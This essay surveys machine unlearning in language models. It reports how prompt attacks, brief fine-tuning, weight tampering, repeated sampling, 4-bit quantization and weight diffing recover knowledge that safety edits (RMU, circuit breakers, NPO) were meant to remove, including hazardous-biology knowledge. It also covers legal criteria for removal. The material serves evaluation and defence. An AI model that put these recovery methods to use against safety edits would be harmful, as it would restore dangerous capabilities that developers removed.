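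They ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering, changed the input vectors, changed later activations, deleted some of the weights, fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, or fine-tuned it on biology papers in one of two ways. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so a prompt couldn't succeed by containing the answer to one of them.

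For some of the methods, the table gives the most successful copy's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The MT-Bench score, a rating of conversation out of 10, shows what condition the model was in before the attacks. Representation rerouting is the method behind circuit breaking. ELM trains the model to respond to hazardous questions as a novice would. TAR, during unlearning, also prepares the model for later tampering.

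| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Prompts recovered a little, much less than tampering did. Part of RMU's rise from 26% to 34% may not come from hidden knowledge, because the best prompt attack also added five points to the score of the original model, which had had nothing removed. The attackers also used 64 of the benchmark's questions, which could have taught them something about how its right answers tend to look.

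The gains from tampering are too big to have come from the model learning the answers during fine-tuning. No run took more than 16 steps or used more than 128 texts. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points, which is over 300 additional right answers.

TAR resisted the attacks best, with 36% accuracy afterward, but the model had lost its fluency, and that damage may partly explain the low score. Gradient difference harmed conversation just as much, yet tampering still raised its accuracy to 67%.

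In these results, which method is better also depends on the attack. Representation rerouting did better than RMU against prompts but worse against tampering. A company that keeps its weights private would therefore choose representation rerouting, while a company that publishes them would choose RMU.

Che and colleagues made a table of how much each attack raised each model's accuracy, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They gave more weight to models that had unlearned a lot while keeping their general abilities. Three principal components explained 89% of the variation in this table. The 11 attacks therefore overlap so much that running all of them gives an evaluator far fewer than 11 independent pieces of evidence.

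But if the attacks differed only in strength, and each model had a single level of resistance, one component should have been nearly enough. The largest component mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia and deleting weights behaved more like the gradient-free prompt attacks. The number of components is a rough guide at best, because 64 of the rows come from only eight training runs.

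### Using fine-tuning to predict prompt attacks

An evaluator can never try every prompt, so it would help if a tampering attack, such as fine-tuning, gave an upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. For 64 of the 65 models in these experiments, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks.

Che and colleagues then checked this with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the authors connected with the institute could see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of how well the most successful prompt attack would do. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

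This is useful evidence, but it isn't the logical implication from the table. An attacker with the weights can always run a prompt attack, whereas a 16-step fine-tuning run just happens to recover more in most cases. The five exceptions came from an attack that most of the authors had not seen, which is the situation a real evaluator faces. All 65 models also descend from the same Llama model.

The estimate can also be too cautious to help with a decision. For representation rerouting, the best prompt reached 28% and tampering reached 66%. A company that offers the model only through a website would learn that prompts will probably not recover more than 66%, but not whether the true figure was nearer 30% or 60%.

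Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on WMDP's biology questions and found that the ranking of methods depends on the attack. Fine-tuning on forget-set text generally recovered more than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school maths, as the proposed order predicts. But gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO tended to resist fine-tuning on forget-set text better than RMU and representation rerouting did, while NPO resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks less well than RMU in the multiple-choice test. Among the refusal-based methods, DPO was the most resistant to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks but had no consistent advantage against fine-tuning on forget-set text.

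Fan and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to adversarial prompts was more closely related to its resistance to relearning on forget-set text than to its resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with Che and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia fine-tuning resembled some prompt attacks. The difference may come from the prompts, since Fan and colleagues searched for theirs using gradients and material from the forgotten subject, while the attacks that resembled Wikipedia fine-tuning used no gradients. The attacker's knowledge may matter as much as whether the attacker changes the prompt or the weights.

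Fan and colleagues suggest that NPO and similar methods resist prompts well partly because they damage the model's ability to write, which would also keep it from revealing anything.

### Repeated sampling

Evaluators usually let the model choose the most probable token at every step, which gives the same answer each time. Deployed chatbots normally draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again can get a different answer. *Leak@k* measures the effect by drawing $k$ answers to a question and keeping the score of the most revealing one. If each answer reveals the fact with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is

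$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 1\%$, the chance of getting the answer at least once in 128 independent tries is 72%. A test that checks only the most likely answer would probably find nothing.

The next table shows the percentage of questions about TOFU's invented authors for which a Llama model with 1 billion weights gave at least one answer that implied the truth. A separate language model judged the answers. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, the defence that *Leak@k* proposes, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the revealing answers to the forget set.

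| | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained model | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

NPO scores 74.5%, but the retrained model, which was trained without data about the authors, scores 62.2%. With 128 tries, a model will often produce a correct answer such as "historical fiction" by chance. Only the gap above the retrained model's score suggests surviving knowledge, and that gap is about 12 points for NPO and 21 points for gradient difference.

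Another example comes from the news articles in MUSE. One question is which new bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. Edited models gave this answer at least once in 64 tries, but so did the retrained model, for which a number near 666 is a natural guess.

RULE's score of 4.1% is far below the retrained model's. That is good if the goal is to keep the true answer from ever appearing. But as with scores below chance, an attacker could in principle infer the true answer by looking for the plausible answer that is always missing.

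*Leak@k* also applies the measure to WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where RMU's score rises with the number of tries. A model that picked letters at random would be right at least once in eight tries on 90% of four-option questions, so the results for written answers are better evidence. The RMU model revealed almost nothing when sampling was close to deterministic, but when sampling was highly random, it revealed answers more often as the number of tries grew.

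In all these tests the evaluator already knows which answer is right. An attacker who can check answers, for instance by trying a password, benefits fully from 128 tries, but one who can't has to guess which of the candidate answers is true.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This requires no training and no knowledge of the deleted data, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed NPO) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that it can bring deleted text back. Models edited by methods with a retain-set term kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, which rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

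Rounding to $N$ bits replaces each weight $w$ in a group by

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, then $\Delta$ is 0.1 with 4 bits. A weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning has moved it to 0.34, it still rounds to 0.3, and the edit is lost. With 8 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.00625, and the two values round to about 0.319 and 0.338, so the edit survives.

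Unlearning usually changes weights very little because developers use small steps and a retain-set term to protect the model's other abilities. If a typical change is 0.001 and the weights are spread evenly between rounding points, 99% of the weights round to the same 4-bit value as before the edit. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation and concludes that, after rounding, the edited model is indistinguishable from the original.

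That conclusion is too strong in general. The remaining 1% of weights each move by a full step of 0.1, which is 100 times the intended change, so the total change in the weights is about the same as before. Rounding makes the edit coarser and noisier, and whether the knowledge returns depends on how well the edit still works after rounding.

Experiments from 2026 also gave mixed results. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) rounded the weights of edited models and a retrained model to 4 bits. The table shows how much of the true text from MUSE's forget set of Harry Potter novels appeared in the output, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their method, MASC, lowers a forgotten token's score only until the token no longer stands out from the likeliest alternatives.

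| | Continuing the novels | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 → 94.0 | 47.1 → 38.1 |
| Retrained model | 14.5 → 14.0 | 30.3 → 24.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 34.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 0.0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 29.0 |
| RMU | 11.1 → 8.4 | 22.4 → 11.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MASC | 0.9 → 0.9 | 30.9 → 25.5 |

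SimNPO had appeared to erase the novels completely, but rounding brought most of the wording back. The result for gradient difference is less clear. Its score on questions rose from 0 to 29, but the rounded retrained model scores 24 without having been trained on the novels, so rounding may have restored little more than the ability to answer questions. Rounding lowered RMU's scores.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, studied low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. When they simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters, accuracy on TOFU's forget set rose from 0.8% to 15.1% for a model edited with gradient difference. This was a partial recovery, since models that had not forgotten scored around 60%. The effect disappeared when they merged the adapters into the main weights before rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning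 via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that merging adapters first makes the edit much more likely to survive 4-bit rounding.

Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, because every model scored zero on the forget set afterwards. These zeros are not evidence that the unlearning survived, since even models that had never forgotten the material fell to zero from about 60%. The simulated rounding had probably broken the models' answers.

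Fan and colleagues compared WMDP with MUSE and found that the removal of hazardous knowledge seems to withstand rounding better than the removal of particular texts. For RMU and the refusal-based methods, rounding reduced general ability more than it reduced accuracy on hazardous questions. *KUDA* (2026), which, like RMU, changes representations, kept its effect on both benchmarks at 4 and 8 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits.

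Quantization is hard to place in the proposed order because it requires the weights, like the strongest attacks in the table, but takes less knowledge than asking an ordinary question. A company could undo its own edit by quantizing the model after it passes an audit at full precision.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge unintentionally. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned BBC news articles and become worse at answering questions in general. Fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions restored its general accuracy and its answers about the articles. The instructions are unlikely to have contained that news, so the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights, though some of the recovery may have come from the model getting better at answering questions in general.

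Fine-tuning an unlearned model doesn't always restore its lost accuracy. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), fine-tuning on Wikipedia left accuracy on WMDP well below the original model's. Models with the paper's proposed defence generally regained more accuracy than models without it.

How much forgotten material a model recovers from training on harmless text seems to depend on the text, which can be unrelated to that material in several senses. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that harmless text restores more the more it overlaps with the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that sentence structure matters more than topic, which plays a limited role. Sentences built like the forgotten ones produced similar representations and gradients in the unlearned model, so training on them moved the weights in much the same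 direction as training on the deleted text. Researchers had previously explained the effect mostly by topic, suggesting for example that a passage about characters from a novel might restore the model's knowledge of the novel.

By that account, fine-tuning on "Lena Ortiz was born in 1971" might do more to bring back Aidan Li's birth year than fine-tuning on a long article about his home town. An evaluator who fine-tunes only on Wikipedia could then miss a weakness that fine-tuning on a customer's staff directory would expose. There would also be no sharp line between unrelated text and related data.

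A control model is needed here as well. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives a retrained model the same fine-tuning as the edited model and counts only what the edited model recovers beyond what the retrained one does. The paper applies this to knowledge-graph embeddings, vectors that represent the people, places and relations in a database of facts. It also cites work on image models in which training on retained data restored the forgotten classes for most unlearning methods but not for a retrained model. That is strong evidence that the edits had left some information about those classes in the models.

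### An attacker who kept the original model

All eight attackers in the table see only the edited model. If an attacker also has the original, no edit can protect what the original reveals. When the concern is dangerous knowledge, no further analysis is needed, because the attacker can ignore the edited model.

Private data carries an additional risk, because an adversary with access to the model from both before and after the removal can compare the two to learn what was deleted. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that updates its model after a deletion request. Users could query the model before and after the update, and business partners may have had both sets of weights.

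Suppose two private messages both have a loss of 2 on the original model, which is too ordinary to show whether either was in the training data. After the update, the first still has a loss of 2, but the second has a loss of 3. A loss of 3 is also ordinary, but the increase suggests that the company removed the second message. Du and colleagues found that an attacker who sees only such losses can often identify deleted texts with confidence.

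They also tested attackers who have both sets of weights. The difference between the weights contains information about the unlearned text. In some tests, the attackers used it to reconstruct deleted texts with more than 80% accuracy, so the deletion had exposed texts it was meant to protect.

The limit for (ε, δ)-unlearning doesn't rule this out. Its proof assumes that the set of weights counted as a success is independent of the unlearned model, but an attacker with the original model can use it to choose that set. Even exact retraining leaves a risk, because the retrained model will usually have a higher loss on the deleted message than the original. Retraining from new random weights should make reconstruction much harder, because the difference between the models then reflects two whole training runs instead of one deletion.

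## Which criterion suits which reason for removal

A developer might receive four requests for removal. A person wants their data deleted, a rights holder objects that the model has copied a text, an employer wants a hiring classifier that ignores gender, and a safety team wants a model that can't help anyone make a weapon. A method that satisfies one request may do nothing to satisfy another, because the people making them object to different things.

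Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace much of the confusion to two different aims that are both called unlearning. One is to take particular data out of training so that they don't influence the weights. The other is to keep certain content out of the model's outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model that never gives out a phone number may still hold it in its weights, and a model retrained without the number could still produce it because it has learned from other examples what phone numbers look like.

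### A person asks for their data to be deleted

Retrain equivalence directly addresses the request of a patient who never agreed to the use of an X-ray, because the patient objects to the use itself. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy when lack of consent is the main complaint. The model may still make inferences about the patient, provided they rest on data the hospital had permission to use.

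Testing a model's answers can mislead when the aim is to remove the influence of a patient's X-ray. The X-ray may still contribute to the model's diagnostic skill even if the model fails every question about the patient, and a model properly retrained without the X-ray may still answer such questions correctly because of other records.

Deletion is not enough to keep a fact about someone secret. If a model has learned from the records of thousands of people similar to a woman, a user who types in her age, address and job may get a correct guess about her health, even if the developer has retrained the model without her records. Only some control on the model's outputs could prevent that.

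Deletion also requires somebody to find the data and decide what the request covers. If a man asks a company to delete all photographs of him, the company has to decide whether that includes family photographs, or pictures in which he is standing in the background. Yoon and colleagues argue that a request to remove listed documents needs no policy decision, which is true once the list exists. California's privacy law also gives businesses only 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension, and few could retrain a large model for every request in that time.

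### When a model counts as free of someone's data

Lawyers still dispute whether the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models as well as stored records. European regulators have more fully answered the related question of whether a model contains personal data at all.

Ireland's data protection authority put that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep GDPR enforcement consistent across countries. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could get it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities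 should consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

This is close to resistance to elicitation with a limited budget. Because the conditions apply to every person, a low average isn't enough. If an attack recovers the addresses of one person in 100,000 from a model trained on two million people's records, it exposes 20 people despite the low rate. The board also expects authorities to consider a wider range of attacks on a public model than on one that only employees can use. Fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge with very few resources, so a published model whose edit can be undone this way would probably not pass.

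The board's test and retrain equivalence can disagree. A retrained model that still gives Aidan Li's birth year from another document would meet retrain equivalence but would not be anonymous. The reverse can happen if a company unlawfully trains a model on patient records and then makes the model anonymous. If the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the board considers that the GDPR would not apply to running it and that the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. The model could therefore keep any general skill it gained from the records, which retrain equivalence would not allow.

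The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, released in draft for public consultation in July 2026, explicitly make anonymity depend on the attacker. The same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another that has the means to identify people. The draft proposes three criteria: nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. Data that meet all three can safely count as anonymous, while a failure on any of them calls for further analysis. But the board expressly leaves aside laws that require erasure of the original data, so a company can't treat passing the test as proof that it has honoured a deletion request.

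On the same day, the board adopted draft guidelines on collecting web data to train generative AI. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the board admits developers can't easily make a model unlearn what it has learned, and criticizes some of the requirements for not taking this into account. For sensitive data that a developer collects unintentionally, the board borrows from a ruling on search engines. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* explains that a developer whose work is similar enough to a search engine's may be able to justify the processing by taking measures within its capabilities. These include deleting the sensitive data from the dataset and using output filters to stop people from extracting it.

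### A rights holder objects to copied text

Copyright protects the wording of a novel but not the facts in it. Questions about the plot are a poor test of removal, because a model may have learned the plot legitimately from reviews. An edit that reduces accuracy on such questions to chance removes knowledge that the author doesn't own. A better test is to give the model the opening of a passage and measure how much of the true continuation it produces, compared with a model retrained without the book.

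Courts also have to decide whether the copy is in the output, the weights or both. In November 2025 a Munich court found that it can be in both. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts such as a request for a song's chorus. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them in the model as well as in its answers. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist in the model only as probabilities spread over many weights. The judgment was at first instance and was not final when Meese described it.

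By that reasoning, an output filter deals with only half of the order. It is less clear how the court would treat an edited model that reproduces none of the text until someone changes its weights. In the Harry Potter test in the previous section, one edit seemed to erase the novels until rounding the weights brought most of the wording back. A rights holder could reasonably argue that most of the wording had been in the weights all along. The developer could reply that the Munich case depended on simple prompts, and that nobody can get the text from the model as it is sold.

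American courts may not reach that argument. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* didn't analyse whether the weights were themselves a copy. It considered memorisation only because a model that recites books might harm the market for them.

Retraining without the work doesn't guarantee lawful outputs either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had licensed holiday photographs they took at Disney World. Retraining without any pictures of the character would be hard, and might also prevent parodies and other lawful uses.

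### An employer wants a classifier that ignores gender

Guardedness is the natural criterion when an employer wants to prevent a hiring classifier from using applicants' gender, because it concerns what information the classifier can use. Retraining on data without a gender column achieves little if names, hobbies and former schools still reveal gender. Asking the model for an applicant's gender is also a poor test, because the model may refuse to answer while its hiring score still depends on gender.

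But "ignores gender" can mean either not using gender or not revealing it. Suppose a job requires a licence, which 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have, and that equal numbers of men and women apply. A rule that accepts exactly the people with a licence doesn't use gender. But someone who guesses "man" for every accepted applicant and "woman" for every rejected one is right 60% of the time, so any representation that contains the licence reveals something about gender. If the employer insists that no classifier may predict gender from the decisions with more than 50% accuracy, the acceptance rates have to be equal. If the employer accepts half of each group, it must reject at least ten licensed men per hundred male applicants and accept at least ten unlicensed women per hundred female applicants.

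An employer who instead wants equal treatment for equally qualified people should guard gender separately among applicants with and without the licence, to prevent the conditional leakage that He and colleagues found in X-rays. The difference in overall acceptance rates will remain. The employer cannot use a theorem to decide which of these aims is fair or lawful.

If only the employer's rule uses the representations, the guarantee needs to cover only rules of that kind. LEACE doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates even for linear rules, so the employer should also compare the rates on new applicants. A relearning attack wouldn't be a useful test here, since no one is trying to retrain the classifier to discriminate.

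### A developer wants a model that can't help with weapons

Resistance to elicitation is the right criterion when the aim is to stop a model from helping people build weapons, because it measures how much help an attacker can still get. The test has to assume the level of access the attacker will have. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, which is reasonable if the company keeps the weights private and tests the model against determined prompting, but not if it publishes the weights.

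When the reason for removal is safety, testing whether a model matches one retrained without a list of documents can mislead badly. That test measures what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, while safety requires unlearning the whole ability. Even matching a model trained without any example of the ability is not enough if a week of inexpensive fine-tuning would make that model dangerous too.

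It is also hard to define what knowledge the ability includes. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, yet few people would want a model that knows no chemistry. A user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule might need the model only to explain one confusing step, an explanation that could be harmless in any other conversation. A model could fail every question about the recipe and still be useful to this user. Evaluators should therefore include tests in which the attacker supplies documents, and a developer should claim only that the model lacks certain knowledge, not that nobody can misuse it.

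### A lab removes its biology papers

Suppose a lab has trained a model on a set of biology papers and now has to remove them. The model correctly answers 70% of 1,000 four-option questions on dangerous biology. A model retrained without the papers still gets 40% right, because general textbooks cover some of the same material.

If each model picks at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, the original has learned 600 answers and gets another 100 right by luck. The retrained model has learned 200 and gets another 200 right by luck. The papers therefore account for 400 of the original's 600 learned answers, and the textbooks for the other 200.

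The lab also has two cheaper edits of the original model. It attacks all four models by fine-tuning them on related text that doesn't contain the answers, with these invented results:

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Retrained without the papers | 40% | 42% |
| Edit A | 40% | 42% |
| Edit B | 26% | 66% |

If the papers' publisher had asked for their deletion, edit A would be the better result because it matches the retrained model, at least on this test. The lab should also check that the two models give similar answers to the same questions, and that edit A has lost any wider skill that came from the papers. Edit B fails the request in two ways. It first scores 14 points below the retrained model, which shows that the edit also blocked knowledge from the textbooks. After the attack it scores 24 points above the retrained model, so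 much of what the model learned from the papers was still in the weights.

If the lab wanted to keep people from learning dangerous biology, edit A would fail. The edited model can still answer 200 of the questions, as can the retrained model, so deleting the papers more accurately wouldn't help. Edit B might be acceptable on a website if skilled people have tried to get around it with prompts and failed. Neither edit would be suitable for publication, since A reveals the textbook knowledge immediately and B returns most of the original model's knowledge after some fine-tuning.

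To make the model safe to publish, the lab would have to extend the target to the dangerous passages in the textbooks. It should first check whether the 200 answers are facts that any biology student knows, because removing those would harm the model and protect nobody. If the only reason for the removal was the publisher's request, taking out the textbook material would be a mistake, because the textbooks' owners never asked for it.

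### Suppression under its own name

A developer who only needs to keep something out of a model's answers has good reason to choose suppression and say so openly. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often sufficient when the aim is to control outputs. It is also the only option when the developer may lawfully keep the information but shouldn't reveal it.

European law has accepted something similar for search engines. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from the results European users see when they search for a person's name. As Bogen and colleagues explain, the ruling didn't necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data, and it allowed measures that "at the very least, seriously discourage" users from reaching the links. They think judges and regulators should likewise ask whether a developer has made reasonable efforts,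 because no method of suppression is perfect.

A company that only suppresses personal data in a model's outputs isn't justified in saying it has deleted the data. A person who hears that their data has been deleted will assume that a thief who steals the weights can't recover it. The EDPB warns that measures aimed at outputs may have no effect on the risk that someone with direct access to a model will extract personal data. A filter may even require the company to keep the data, since software has to recognise an address to block it. A company that mistakes suppression for removal may also conclude that its model is anonymous and that the GDPR no longer applies to it.

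Some researchers would keep "unlearning" as a name for all of these aims and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this compromise if each qualifier also determines what counts as evidence. Otherwise a developer could still promise data unlearning and offer a low quiz score as evidence.

### What a claim of removal should state

A claim that others can check needs six pieces of information:

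- Target: the exact documents, the attribute or the ability that the developer meant to remove, and whether the aim was to remove its influence or to prevent its disclosure.
- Reference: the result that would count as success, such as the score of a retrained model, the score of a named substitute for one, or a fixed limit on dangerous help.
- Adversary: what the attackers could see and change, and what they already knew. For guardedness, this is the family of classifiers and any other information they had, such as a diagnosis.
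- Budget: how many prompts, examples and training steps the attackers used, how many settings they tried and how much computing power they had.
- Control: how the same attack performed on a model that never had the target, so that readers can tell recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.
- Damage: how the edit changed other abilities, especially closely related ones, compared with the reference as well as with the original model.

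The EDPB also wants developers to record who tested a model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. It cautions that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

An honest claim about edit B could be short. The lab wanted to stop the model from answering 1,000 listed questions on dangerous biology, aiming for a score of 25%. The edited model scores 26%, and ten specialists without access to the weights never got it above 30% in a week of prompting. Fine-tuning on 100 related texts raises the score to 66%, while the same fine-tuning raises a model retrained without the papers only from 40% to 42%. Accuracy on ordinary biology fell by three points. A customer could see from this that the knowledge is still in the weights and that the protection depends on the lab keeping them private.
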